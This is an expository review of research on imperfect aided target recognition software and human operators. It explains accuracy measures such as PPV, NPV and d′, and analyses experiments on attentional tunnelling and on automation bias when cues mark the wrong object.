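# Imperfect target cueing aids and how well their operators detect targets

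## Target cueing aids and how their errors are counted

A target cueing aid is software that searches a sensor image or a live scene for things that resemble targets and marks them, usually with a box. A person then looks at the marked places and the rest of the scene and decides what is there. Armed forces call such software aided target recognition (AiTR) or automatic target cueing. Radiologists use similar software to read scans, and air traffic controllers use it to spot aircraft on course to pass too close to each other. All of these aids miss some targets and mark some things that are not targets. Experiments, most of them in simulators and laboratories, have measured how these errors affect the people who use the aids.

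The US Army is developing a target cueing aid for infantry squads. A squad that flies a small drone now needs someone to watch its video for long stretches as it searches large areas. Lafontaine (2025), in *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*, described trials at Fort Irwin, California, in which a drone took off, searched an area and reported the objects its software had detected, with nobody steering it. A squad leader who tried the system liked the prospect of choosing which detection to nominate for an attack. The Army had not fielded the system as of August 2025. The article comes from the public affairs office of the research centre behind the project, and it contains no figures on how many people and vehicles the software missed or how often it reported something that was neither.

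De Maio and Becker (1994), in *Aided Targeting System Simulation Evaluation*, tested twelve Apache helicopter aviators in a simulated cockpit. The helicopter rose from behind cover, scanned a strip of ground 45 degrees wide with an infrared sensor, and dropped back out of sight. The aviator then reviewed the software's detections, which appeared as small pictures, six at a time. He touched "yes" or "no" for each, labeled the accepted ones, for example as tank or truck, and transmitted the finished list. He could also step through the full frames of imagery, where partial boxes marked the detections, and add targets that had no box.

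### Detecting, identifying and engaging

That aviator may have to detect, identify and engage a target at each box. Detecting means establishing that something is there. Identifying means establishing whether it is, for example, a tank or a truck, a live vehicle or a wreck, a friend or an enemy. Engaging means acting against it, and that decision also depends on orders and risks that an image can't show.

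Engineers split identification further. *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology* (Ratches, 2011) describes the software's work as a sequence from noise removal through detection to classification, recognition and identification. De Maio and Becker simulated two aids, one that used coarse labels (tracked, wheeled) and one that used finer labels (tank, truck, personnel carrier, air-defence unit). When either aid detected an object, it labelled it correctly 60% of the time.

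An unlabelled box helps the operator detect a possible target but leaves them to work out what it is. *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) uses "cueing" for software that points out regions of interest and "recognition" for software that also supplies the type of target. Its experiment used unlabelled boxes. Twelve observers searched radar images for a Scud missile launcher, with four boxes on each aided image. A lorry of roughly similar build stood near the launcher, and in two thirds of the aided images both vehicles had a box, so the observer still had to tell them apart.

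The gap is wider when the target is a person. In *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022), forty soldiers guarded a virtual checkpoint. On each trial a uniformed figure walked towards them among civilians, and they had to read his camouflage as friendly or hostile and let him pass or shoot. In one block of trials a yellow box surrounded him whichever side he was on. The box could help a participant find him, and it contained no information about whether to fire. (Identifying and engaging come down to the same button press in this task. The Army's drone trials kept them apart, since somebody still had to nominate a detection.)

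Experimenters should score detection and identification separately. In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, an aid improved detection, especially at night, and participants also identified cued targets better than uncued ones. A single score for targets both detected and correctly identified would have combined the two effects.

### The four outcomes and the measures built on them

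At each place an aid examines, it does one of four things: it marks a real target (a hit), leaves a real target unmarked (a miss), marks something that is not a target (a false alarm), or marks nothing where there is no target (a correct rejection). The operator's answers are classified the same way but can differ from the aid's. For example, an operator can reject a box drawn around a real tank or find a tank that has no box.

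Suppose a scene has 1,000 locations, 20 of which contain targets. The aid marks 90% of the targets and 10% of everything else.

| | Target present (20) | No target (980) |
|---|---|---|
| Cue (116) | 18 hits | 98 false alarms |
| No cue (884) | 2 misses | 882 correct rejections |

All the standard measures of accuracy come from these four counts.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
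| Base rate | (hits + misses) ÷ all locations | 20 ÷ 1,000 = 2% |
| Hit rate | hits ÷ (hits + misses) | 18 ÷ 20 = 90% |
| False-alarm rate | false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct rejections) | 98 ÷ 980 = 10% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | hits ÷ (hits + false alarms) | 18 ÷ 116 = 15.5% |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | correct rejections ÷ (correct rejections + misses) | 882 ÷ 884 = 99.8% |
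| Reliability | (hits + correct rejections) ÷ all locations | 900 ÷ 1,000 = 90% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) | 1.28 − (−1.28) = 2.56 |

Hit rate is the share of targets that the aid marks, and false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets that it marks. PPV is the share of the aid's alerts that are correct, and NPV is the share of its non-alerts that are correct. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2017) calls the first two rates the developer's view and the other two the operator's. A developer running a test knows where the targets are, while an operator knows only that a box has appeared, and in the example five out of six boxes are false. Cazares's own example is an air cargo scanner that catches 90 of 100 dangerous parcels and wrongly flags 500 of 10,000 harmless ones, which gives a hit rate of 90%, a false-alarm rate of 5% and a PPV of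 15%.

The two views come apart because targets are rare. With base rate *b*, hit rate *H* and false-alarm rate *F*, Bayes' theorem gives

PPV = *bH* ÷ (*bH* + (1 − *b*)*F*)

NPV = (1 − *b*)(1 − *F*) ÷ ((1 − *b*)(1 − *F*) + *b*(1 − *H*))

If half the locations contained targets, the aid with a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate would have a PPV and an NPV of 90%. At a base rate of 2%, its PPV would be 15.5%. The base rate matters when interpreting experiments because, as Schuler (2024) notes in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, dangerous events are rare in the world and experimenters make them more common in the laboratory. The dissertation's worked example has a base rate of 40%, a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40%, which gives a PPV of 57%. If only 2% of locations held targets, the same aid's PPV would be about 4%, and volunteers who had learned to act on its cues at the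 higher base rate would have little reason to keep doing so.

In the checkpoint experiment, the software boxed the uniformed figure on every aided trial, but it also had a one-in-three chance of boxing each of the 15 civilians. On average it drew five false boxes for each true one, which gives a PPV of about 17%.

An aid with a high NPV can still miss a meaningful share of the targets. In the example, an operator who checks only the 116 marked locations skips 88% of the locations but misses a tenth of the targets, because two targets are among the 884 unmarked locations. Cazares makes a related point about screening in stages, where threats that the first stage misses never reach the second. PPV and NPV matter separately because people respond separately to cues, which researchers call compliance, and to the absence of cues, which they call reliance.

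### Why no threshold removes both kinds of error

The last measure in the table, d′ ("d-prime"), comes from signal detection theory, which usually treats the aid as scoring each location by the strength of the evidence that a target is there. Scores for empty locations vary around one average, and scores for targets vary around a higher one. If both sets of scores follow normal curves of the same width, d′ is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve. For example, *z*(0.90) is 1.28 because 90% of the curve lies below a point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. A d′ of 0 means the aid does no better than chance, and Schuler puts near-perfect discrimination at about 5.

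The aid cues every location whose number exceeds its threshold. At a d′ of 2.56, some rocks score higher than some tanks, so any threshold will miss some tanks or cue some rocks. The expected counts below, rounded to whole locations, show the effect of changing the threshold while d′ stays fixed.

| Threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | PPV | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
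| Strict | 12 | 8 | 10 | 970 | 55% | 98.2% |
| Middle | 18 | 2 | 98 | 882 | 15.5% | 90.0% |
| Lenient | 20 | 0 | 398 | 582 | 5% | 60.2% |
| Never cues | 0 | 20 | 0 | 980 | none | 98.0% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the strict one removes 88 false alarms but misses six more targets. Moving from the middle threshold to the lenient one detects the last two targets but adds 300 false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe (2007) make the general point in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* that false alarms multiply when dangerous events are rare and the designer insists on few misses.

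Only better evidence reduces misses and false alarms at the same time. De Maio and Becker compared an aid that used infrared alone with one that combined infrared and radar, each at two thresholds. For the infrared aid, lowering the threshold raised the chance of detecting a given target from 0.6 to 0.9 and raised false alarms from 3.6 to 19.8 per scan. For the combined aid, the same gain in detection raised false alarms only from 0.6 to 4.5 per scan. These are design values, which De Maio and Becker produced by placing more or fewer rocks, cows, dead trees and wrecked vehicles in the scene, not by measuring real equipment. The pattern matches the theory's prediction, but the exact trade-off between detections and false alarms could differ on a real sensor.

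The right threshold depends on the consequences of each type of error. Missing ten threats in a hundred may be tolerable on one mission and unacceptable on another, as Cazares remarks, and no accuracy statistic can show which.

### What reliability hides

Experiments most often report reliability, the percentage of cases the aid gets right. Reliability is easy to misread when nearly every location is empty, because nearly all the correct cases are then correct rejections, which an aid can get without cueing anything. In the table above, the aid in the bottom row never cues anything and is 98% reliable, while the aid that finds 18 of the 20 targets is 90% reliable.

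The formula also weighs a miss and a false alarm equally. The strict threshold has a much higher reliability than the middle one, though it leaves eight tanks unmarked and the middle one leaves only two. In 2007, Wickens and Dixon published an estimate that aids start to help at a reliability of about 0.70. That estimate should therefore be read alongside the base rate and the mix of errors in the experiments behind it.

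Another difficulty is that in many scenes nobody can say how many correct rejections there were. Parcels come one at a time, so a tester can count the harmless ones that passed without an alarm. But a road that may have bombs under it is continuous. Cazares asks how often a detector should get credit for silence over empty road, whether every ten metres, every metre or every centimetre. Suppose the 1,000-location scene is divided into 10,000 locations, with the same 20 targets, 18 hits and 98 false alarms. The false-alarm rate falls from 10% to 1%, reliability rises from 90% to 99%, and d′ rises from 2.56 to about 3.6, although the operator sees exactly the same boxes. PPV stays at 15.5% because its formula doesn't use correct rejections.

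In air traffic data, the measured reliability of a warning aid depended heavily on whether correct non-warnings were counted. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) examined software that warns controllers of aircraft likely to come too close together. Using recorded traffic from the Chicago control centre, shifted in time to create conflicts, the analysts counted every pair of aircraft that came within 30 nautical miles and 5,000 feet of each other. A real conflict was a pair that came within 5 miles and 1,000 feet. The best version of the software was 94.8% reliable when all the distant pairs that correctly drew no warning were counted as successes, and 24.4% reliable when none were. Rein and colleagues regard both figures as extremes and wanted to ask controllers which pairs they would ever have worried about, which seems the right way to decide what to count. The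 software's PPV was 24.5%, or about three false warnings for each true one.

Testers who cannot count correct rejections can report false alarms per scan, as De Maio and Becker did, or per square kilometre or per hour. Cazares warns that defence documents sometimes use "false alarm rate" for such counts, for the share of non-targets marked, and for positive predictive value (PPV), so readers need to know the denominator to interpret a quoted rate.

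The PPV also depends on what counts as a target. See and colleagues showed 180 aided images with four boxes each, 720 boxes in all. The launcher had a box in 120 of those images, so the PPV was 17% if only the launcher counts. Some of the other boxes marked the lorry or a communications van. If any military vehicle counts, and assuming one box per vehicle, 300 of the 720 boxes were correct, or 42%. An analyst who wanted only the launcher would consider the boxes on the other vehicles wrong, but one looking for any sign of a missile unit would find them useful.

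### How experimenters measure the operator

Experimenters use two main designs to study how an aid affects the person using it. In the single-task design, the participant does only the aided task, like the observers who searched radar images for the launcher. In the dual-task design, the participant also does a concurrent task. Schuler lists word searches, a compass-positioning task and tracking tasks among those researchers have used. The soldiers at the virtual checkpoint had to report a civilian who appeared in a nearby window while they judged the approaching figure. On half the trials, the civilian appeared only once the soldier was looking at that figure, so that nobody could do well by watching the windows.

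Whether participants have a second task affects what an experiment can detect. A volunteer with no other task has time to inspect all 116 boxes in the worked example and reject the 98 false ones, but someone who is also flying does not, and may skip boxes or neglect the flying. An aid might also leave detection unchanged but free attention for flying, which only a score on the flying task would show. Experiments need to report both scores because participants trade performance on one task for performance on the other. Some experimenters use payment or points to set which task takes priority. Of the 34 comparisons of aided and unaided work that Rein and colleagues assembled, 19 came from people who had only the aided task, so estimates from that literature reflect operators with time to check more than those without it.

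Either design needs an unaided baseline, a condition in which people do the same work on the same imagery with no cues. In De Maio and Becker's experiment, aviators using the aids and aviators searching by hand together missed only 42 of 3,095 targets. The two groups did equally well, under what De Maio and Becker describe as optimal viewing. Had the experiment included only aided trials, the detection rate of over 98% would have looked like an effect of the software. The aids did reduce exposure. The helicopter spent 258 seconds in view of the enemy when the aviator searched by hand and between 37 and 61 seconds when the software scanned. But aviators with the infrared-only aid took as long to finish the target list as aviators with no aid.

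For a fair baseline, the unaided person should have all the raw information that the aid works from. Otherwise, the comparison measures the effect of the extra information as well as the cueing. When Rein and colleagues re-examined the studies behind the 0.70 estimate, they dropped four because the baseline was not comparable enough with the aided conditions. They dropped three more because the original analyses had compared the baseline with an average over several aids of different reliability, which can show no effect when a good aid helped and a poor one did harm. See and colleagues avoided a common weakness by showing the same 180 images to the same twelve observers with and without boxes, so easier images or better observers could not explain a difference.

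## Cued targets found, uncued targets missed

A cue speeds up search because the person has fewer objects to inspect. Warden (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, explains the saving with a standard psychological model in which people inspect objects one at a time and stop when they reach the target. In a scene with one target and *N* other objects, the average time is

unaided search time = *a* + *tN*/2

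Here *t* is the time it takes to inspect an object and reject it, and *a* is the time it takes to confirm the target and respond. The formula halves *N* because people have, on average, gone through half the other objects by the time they reach the target. If a cue always marks the target, they inspect only one object:

cued search time = *a* + *t*

The table uses invented values of 1 second for *a* and 0.25 seconds for *t*.

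| Other objects (*N*) | Unaided, no target present | Unaided, target present | Cued target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 s | 2.5 s | 1.25 s |
| 24 | 7 s | 4 s | 1.25 s |
| 48 | 13 s | 7 s | 1.25 s |

The cue saves *t*(*N*/2 − 1) seconds, which is 1.25 seconds among 12 objects and 5.75 seconds among 48. An unaided person takes longest (*a* + *tN* seconds) when the scene has no target, because they have to check every object.

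The model simplifies how people search. People notice a bright orange tent on a green hillside at once, however many bushes surround it, and they look first where they expect targets to be. Warden treats the formula as a reasonable approximation for harder searches.

Warden's first experiment partly tests this. Students searched photographs of open ground on a wide monitor for a rock, a log or a piece of metal or plastic that they had just studied for three seconds. As the number of objects rose from 12 to 24 to 37, the average search time without a cue rose from 3.88 to 4.89 to 6.25 seconds. With a cue, it rose from 2.80 to 3.16 to 3.58 seconds. Each extra object added about 0.09 seconds to an unaided search and 0.03 seconds to a cued one.

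Under the model, extra objects should add nothing to a cued search. But some of Warden's cues, such as a picture of the target without its location, left part of the search to the participants, and some pointed at the wrong object. Participants also had to watch for a second, more important kind of target, which Warden suggests may account for some of the extra checking.

Cues also save time in searches for real objects. In *Visual Search in Augmented Reality*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues seated 25 volunteers among 32 toy-block models, wearing see-through headsets that could draw cues over the room. The volunteers took an average of 10.2 seconds to find a given model without a cue, 4.87 seconds with an arrow pointing to it, and 9.21 seconds with a picture of it, which still left them the whole room to search. NUILab's *visual search notifications*, a research laboratory's summary of its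 own work, reports that a line leading the eye to the targets saved 7.47 seconds in a search for several targets all around the person.

### What a directed search leaves out

An unaided searcher looks at many other objects before finding the target and may notice something important among them. Suppose the searcher is looking for a tank in the scene with 48 other objects, and the scene also contains a bomb at a random place. An unaided searcher who checks the objects in random order has an even chance of reaching the bomb before the tank. If a cueing aid draws a box around the tank and the searcher goes straight to it, they will inspect the bomb only if it stands out or is close to the tank.

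A cue can therefore lead to misses simply because the searcher finishes sooner and has seen less. This would be easy to fix, since the searcher has saved 5.75 seconds and could use some of that time to search the rest of the scene.

Attentional tunnelling is a stronger claim. Warden follows Wickens's 2005 definition, in which attention stays on one source of information too long, so the person fails to notice something else or neglects another task. A searcher in this state would overlook the bomb even if they had time to look for it and were told to. Experimenters usually infer tunnelling from the number of uncued targets people miss, but they can't distinguish it from stopping the search early by that number alone.

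Clutter on the display can also cause misses. An arrow or a line of figures on a transparent display can hide or crowd a small object behind it. Warden and colleagues blame clutter for some of the missed targets in earlier studies of helmet-mounted displays, which project symbols in front of the wearer's eyes.

These mechanisms all concern an uncued target that competes with a cued one. Operators can also miss a target when the aid fails to mark something it was built to find, such as a tank, and no cue appears. The operator may assume from the lack of cues that the scene is empty and stop searching. This kind of miss begins with an error by the aid, which a lower threshold might have prevented.

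An operator can miss an unexpected target even when the aid works perfectly. The software marks the tank and the operator finds it, but neither detects the bomb beside it. Lowering the threshold doesn't help if the software can't recognise bombs. Warden gives the example of a car that alerts its driver to pedestrians but hasn't been trained to detect potholes.

Both losses can occur in the same scene, for example when an aid marks one tank and misses another. The operator then has a cue to follow and a reason to think the aid has found everything.

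### The nuclear device beside the tank

The main early evidence comes from *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998). Sixteen people, eight of them army personnel, sat one at a time in a ten-foot-square room with computer images of hilly terrain on three walls. They wore glasses that simulated a helmet-mounted display. On every trial, they had to find a tank, soldier or land mine in the terrain, say whether a tank or soldier was friend or foe, and report the target's compass bearing.

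Every tank and half the mines had a cue, but none of the soldiers did. The cue was an arrow that pointed towards the target and turned into a sighting mark once the target came into view. While searching for targets, participants also watched a bar grow on the display and had to press a button within five seconds of it passing a marker.

A nuclear device, which was never cued, also appeared on two of the twenty trials in each block, within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier. The experimenters told participants that reporting it took precedence over everything else, and made it contrast more with the background than the other targets did. The device was "unexpected" only in the sense of being rare, because participants had already seen it in practice.

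Participants found the device on 72% of the trials in which it appeared near an uncued soldier and on 53% of those in which it appeared near a cued tank, a statistically significant difference (*p* = .002). They found nearly all the tanks and soldiers, although the device mattered more and was easier to see.

The mines allow a cleaner test of how the lack of a cue affects detection of an ordinary target, because the same object appeared both with and without a cue. Participants found cued mines much faster. They detected more than 90% of the mines whether cued or not, and the difference in accuracy was not significant (*p* = .17). So the lack of a cue slowed detection but caused few if any extra misses.

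That result depends on the design of the mine trials. Every trial contained a target, and participants searched until they found one, so the absence of a cue was never a reason to stop. An operator who watches hours of mostly empty terrain has to decide when to give up on a scene, and the mine trials don't measure how many unmarked targets that operator would miss.

The device trials have a limitation of their own: each trial ended with the first target the participant reported. Someone who reported the tank had no chance to go on and report the device. The detection rate for the device is therefore partly the result of a race between two objects, and a cue gives one of them a head start. (A tank may also be easier to spot than a soldier, with or without an arrow.)

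The response times fit this reading. Participants who detected the device did so faster, on average, than they detected the cued tank or the uncued soldier. Yeh and colleagues describe this as a trade of accuracy for speed, but a race would produce the same pattern. Participants who were slow to reach the device would usually have reported the other target first, so their slow detections would not be included in the average.

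The 19-point loss matters in practice whatever its cause, because a scout who reports a tank and moves on has still missed the device. But the experiment is weaker evidence that the cue held people's attention despite their instructions.

Another result suggests that clutter played a part. Half the participants saw symbols that lined up with the terrain, including a compass scale along the horizon, and the other half saw symbols at fixed places on the display. On the soldier trials, the first group found the device more often (*p* = .05). The cueing arrow can't have caused the difference, because it didn't appear on those trials, but the compass scale may have. With only eight people in each group, the result is suggestive at best.

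### Less reliable cues and wider attention

If people miss the device because they trust the cue, they should find it more often when they trust the cue less. Yeh and Wickens (2000), in *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, tested sixteen military personnel who searched simulated terrain for camouflaged targets. Half steered through the terrain, and half watched the route someone else had steered. All of them also had to relate what they saw to the layout of the terrain. The cues were right either every time or 75% of the time.

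The cues helped participants find expected targets but drew attention away from unexpected ones. When the cues were only 75% reliable, participants found more of the unexpected targets that appeared with a cued object. The lower reliability gave them reason to check the scene themselves, and they apparently saw more of it.

Yeh's doctoral dissertation, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (2000), describes the same results, so it isn't independent support. It adds that the extra demands of steering affected how participants performed when the cues were unreliable. Neither steering nor image realism directly changed how much participants trusted the display.

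The finding is a weak reason to build a less accurate aid. A cue that is wrong a quarter of the time misdirects the operator that often, and according to Warden's account of the later journal article by Yeh and Wickens, unreliable cues made people worse at finding the cued targets. Better detection of unexpected targets would have to make up for these losses, and unexpected targets are by definition rare.

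In *Head-Up vs. Head-Down* (2001), Yeh, Wickens and colleagues compared cues on a helmet-mounted display with cues on a handheld one. Participants again searched terrain for hidden targets and reported their direction while monitoring the display. In one experiment the cues pointed only roughly at the target, and in the other the display was more cluttered. Cues helped overall, but slightly less when they were off by more than 7.5 degrees. The imprecise cues also lowered participants' trust, and after the aid unexpectedly failed, this lower trust was associated with attention to a wider area.

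The 2001 experiment lowered trust by making cues vague, while the 2000 experiment did so by making some cues wrong. Their results point in the same direction, which supports the idea that trust governs how much of the scene people search. However, the 2000 experiment measured detection of unexpected targets beside cued objects, while the 2001 experiment measured the breadth of attention after a failure.

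According to Warden and colleagues, this series of studies showed that helmet-mounted cues had a clear advantage over cues that people had to look down to see, and a smaller disadvantage, in that people missed small uncued targets behind the symbols. Warden also cites a 2003 article in the series, which found that people missed more uncued targets on more immersive displays.

### Three larger experiments with a weaker result

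Warden returned to the question with many more people. In each of three experiments, students looked for one routine object per trial. On one trial in six, the scene also contained an explosive device, such as a landmine or a pipe bomb, which was never cued. They were told to prioritize the device but also to find the routine object. They could select both before pressing a key to move on.

The cues included arrows, outlines, lines, small maps and pictures, alone and in pairs. The cues were always right in one half of each experiment. In the other half, they marked the wrong object on one trial in six, and participants often accepted it.

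The first experiment used a monitor that filled 128 degrees of the participant's view. The second used a see-through headset and a virtual scene about 157 degrees wide. The headset could show only 43 degrees of the scene at a time. In the third, participants wore a virtual-reality headset and moved along a path through a three-dimensional landscape. The table gives the results for the routine object, with right and wrong cues combined.

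| | Desktop | See-through headset | Virtual reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 47 | 33 | 40 |
| Objects in the scene | 12, 24 or 37 | 18 | 22 |
| Search time without a cue | 5.0 s | 8.6 s | 13.2 s |
| Search time with a cue | 3.2 s | 4.5 s | 9.0 s |
| Errors without a cue | 13.5% | 25.1% | 45.0% |
| Errors with a cue | 4.5% | 7.5% | 15.2% |

Cues cut search time by a third to a half and errors by about two thirds on all three displays, even though some of the cues were wrong.

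The results for the explosive device were much less clear. On the desktop, participants missed it on 47.7% of trials when the routine object had a cue and 43.5% when it had none, but the difference was not significant. With the see-through headset, they missed it on about 64% of trials, and the cue again made no significant difference. In virtual reality, they missed it somewhat more often when the routine object had a cue, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 3 percentage points fewer misses to 17 more.

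When Warden pooled the three experiments, the cue still had no significant effect on how often people missed the device (*t*(118) = 1.50, *p* = .14, *d* = 0.12). The interval for the effect ran from 1 point fewer misses to 10 points more.

On the desktop, Warden also analysed the most effective cue separately, because earlier work had suggested that the best cues do the most harm when they are wrong. This cue was a line from the centre of the screen to the routine object. Participants missed the device about 11 points more often with it than with no cue, but the difference was not quite significant (*p* = .067). Warden made several comparisons on the same data, so a result this close to the significance threshold could easily be chance. Pairs of cues led to no more misses of the device than single cues did.

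### Why the results differ

Low statistical power explains part of the disagreement. On the desktop and the see-through headset, the explosive device appeared to each participant on 30 trials with a cue and 2 without one (22 and 2 in virtual reality). A person's miss rate without a cue could therefore only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Splitting the same trials equally between cued and uncued would have roughly halved the random error from this source.

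The width of the pooled interval implies that the test had about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 8 points, but only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a difference of 4 or 5 points, the range of Warden's estimate. The non-significant result is therefore compatible with slight tunnelling, but the 19-point loss in the 1998 experiment is well outside Warden's interval.

The 1998 estimate is also uncertain, since it comes from only sixteen people. Its test statistic implies a range of roughly 8 to 30 points. A true loss of 8 to 10 points would barely fit both sets of data, so chance alone could explain the gap, but that is somewhat unlikely. Differences in experimental design probably explain some of it.

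The most important difference is probably how a trial ended. In the 1998 study, the first report ended the trial, so participants whom the cue led quickly to the tank could no longer report the device. Warden's participants could select the routine object and keep looking. The loss was smaller in Warden's study, as expected if much of the 1998 loss came from stopping early.

Warden's participants also had no concurrent task, so they had time to search again after finding the cued object. Participants in the 1998 study had to watch the bar, and those in the 2000 study had to keep track of the terrain.

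In half of Warden's cued trials, participants knew that the cue might be wrong, and in both halves they were told to check each object before selecting it. Yeh and Wickens found that people are more likely to notice unexpected targets when cues are less reliable. Combining the two halves would therefore understate any tunnelling that perfectly reliable cues produced.

Expectancy may also have mattered. Warden's device appeared on one trial in six, compared with one in ten in the 1998 experiment, which gave participants more reason to look for it. But they missed it at least as often as the earlier participants missed theirs, so the higher frequency can't have made them very watchful. Neither experiment measured real surprise, because an object can be truly unexpected only once per person, and participants who had met a device several times would expect another.

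The device's visibility doesn't explain the difference. Warden softened the contrast of every object so that none would stand out, while the nuclear device in the 1998 experiment was made more visible than the other targets. The cue did more harm in 1998, even though the device's visibility should have reduced the harm by making the device easier to notice on the way to a cued object.

The type of display is also an unlikely explanation. The see-through headset cut off more peripheral vision than the desktop and virtual-reality displays did, but the cue had no significant effect on how often participants missed the device with any of them. But each experiment had so few uncued trials that a moderate difference between displays would have been hard to detect.

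The experimenters usually placed the device near the cued object, which limits what either set of results can show about the rest of a scene. In 1998 the device was within 15 degrees of the tank or soldier. On Warden's desktop it was within seven inches of the routine object, and in virtual reality at most one object lay between them. Participants who followed the cue were therefore looking close to the device. With the see-through headset, about three objects separated the device from the routine object, and participants missed the device more often than on the desktop, but the search was also harder in other ways. The cue would not help people find a device on the far side of the scene, and they could miss it more often than these experiments suggest.

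## Cues on the wrong object and their effect on identification

A cue can also send the operator to the wrong object. Automation bias here means accepting a marked object that is not the target, even though the object is in plain view and a careful look would show the mistake. Warden treats this as an error of commission because the operator acts on bad advice. An operator who reports the cued tank but overlooks the nuclear device beside it makes an error of omission, because they follow a correct cue and fail to look elsewhere. Searching more of the scene would help that operator, but it does little for one who has already accepted the wrong object.

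According to Warden, participants in the 2001 journal article by Yeh and Wickens accepted wrongly cued objects 40% of the time. An error rate alone can't distinguish people who select a wrong object with hardly a glance from those who inspect it, notice that something is off, and accept it anyway because of the cue, since both press the same button.

### An arrow, a map and a picture

Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, compared three headset cues in a larger version of the toy-block search. They analysed results from 56 students, who sat in a room with 48 block models spread across 180 degrees on the floor, a table and a shelf. Before each search, the headset displayed the target for five seconds. The students then searched with an arrow that always pointed to a model in the room, a small overhead map with one model boxed, a picture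 of the target that stayed on the display, or no cue.

Many models looked alike, and students without a cue chose the right one only 65% of the time.

The cues were always correct for half the students, while for the other half each cue was wrong on two of its twelve trials. On those trials, a lookalike replaced the target in the room, and the arrow and the map marked the lookalike. It differed from the target in, for example, colour and shape. The correct response was to select a blue practice block, which stood for "not present". The experimenters warned this group that the cues might be wrong, but gave no feedback that would help the students learn when they were.

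The arrow was the fastest cue, about ten seconds faster than no cue. The map was two or three seconds slower than the arrow. The picture made students slower than they were with no cue, probably because they compared each candidate closely with the image.

Students answered correctly 89% of the time when the arrow was right and 13% of the time when it was wrong. Results with a wrong map were almost identical to those with a wrong arrow. With the picture, accuracy fell from 80% when it was right to 43% when it was wrong. (The paper also gives 57% as the share of correct "not present" answers with the picture, but its later arithmetic uses an error rate of about 60%, so 43% is almost certainly the right figure.) Warden and colleagues conclude that the cue that helps most when it is right also does the most harm when it is wrong.

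However, the picture still showed the true target on the lookalike trials, so students could compare the lookalike with it. Those who answered wrongly had found a model themselves and accepted it, though the picture may have led them to expect that the target was in the room. The 30-point gap between the arrow and the picture therefore combines two effects, because the arrow both directed students to the lookalike and left them with only their memory of the target to check it against.

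A better baseline would be how often people choose the lookalike with no cue. The experimenters made eight lookalikes, two for each condition, so the unaided block apparently included two trials with a lookalike, but the paper doesn't report them separately.

### Why students rarely overrode the arrow

Response times give some idea of what the students were doing on the lookalike trials.

| | Arrow | Map | Picture |
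|---|---|---|---|
| Average time when they answered wrongly | 11.3 s | 15.0 s | 37.6 s |
| Average time when they answered "not present" | 41.0 s | 38.3 s | 52.1 s |

Warden and colleagues interpret the short times as blind following and the long ones as careful inspection of the marked object. But nobody can be sure that a target is absent without searching the rest of the room. The researchers estimate that students took about 0.4 seconds to check each object, so checking 48 objects would take about 19 seconds, which accounts for much of the 30-second difference with the arrow. Because overriding the arrow was slow, students asked to be both fast and accurate had a reason to settle for a close match.

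The students didn't follow the arrow completely blindly, since they took longer when it was wrong than when it was right. But they would have scored higher by always selecting the marked model. The arrow was correct on ten of the twelve trials that included it, so that strategy would have scored 83%, while the reported accuracies work out at about 76%. On average, students got 1.1 of the ten correctly cued trials wrong and gained only about a quarter of a trial by rejecting the arrow when it was wrong.

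This complicates the idea that the operators simply trusted the aid too much, because they did check but remembered the target too poorly for checking to be worthwhile. If selecting an object meant shooting at it, a soldier who always followed such an arrow would still be making a serious mistake, because a wrong selection would do far more harm than a missed target.

The picture would have produced more correct answers than the arrow only with a less accurate aid. If students' accuracy on right and wrong trials stayed the same, the two cues would score equally when about 77% of the arrows were right. At the 83% in the experiment, the arrow scored about 76% and the picture about 74%. (The assumption is doubtful, since people who meet more errors usually check more.)

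### Wrong cues in the three larger experiments

Warden's three later experiments also included wrong cues. The figures below come from the half of each experiment in which some cues were wrong.

| | Desktop | See-through headset | Virtual reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors, cue right | 2.8% | 3.3% | 13.1% |
| Errors, no cue | 13.2% | 24.8% | 47.5% |
| Errors, cue wrong | 24.7% | 51.0% | 57.7% |
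| Difference between wrong and right cues (*d*) | 1.10 | 1.42 | 1.64 |
| Search time, cue right | 3.1 s | 4.4 s | 9.3 s |
| Search time, cue wrong | 5.5 s | 7.0 s | 12.4 s |

The statistic *d* expresses a difference in standard deviations, and psychologists conventionally call anything above 0.8 large. The values here are larger than the harm done by a wrong cue because they compare it with a right cue, so they also include the help that participants lost. Virtual reality has the largest *d*, but a wrong cue there added only 10 percentage points to the unaided error rate, compared with 26 on the see-through headset.

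Some participants rejected the marked object and then failed to find the real target, and the error rate counts them too. A rough correction is possible. Suppose that a share *b* of participants accept the marked object, and that the rest search as well as they would with no cue, making errors at the unaided rate *u*. The error rate with a wrong cue, *E*, is then

*E* = *b* + (1 − *b*)*u*

and so

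*b* = (*E* − *u*) ÷ (1 − *u*)

This gives an acceptance rate of about 13% on the desktop, 35% on the see-through headset and 19% in virtual reality. The same calculation gives 80% for the arrow in the 2023 experiment.

The gap most likely comes from which object the wrong cue marked. In 2023 the wrong cue marked a deliberate lookalike, and the true target was absent. Warden's later cues marked another object in the scene, apparently not chosen for its resemblance to the target, so a participant looking for a log could find the cue on a piece of metal. On the desktop and the see-through headset, the true target was also still present.

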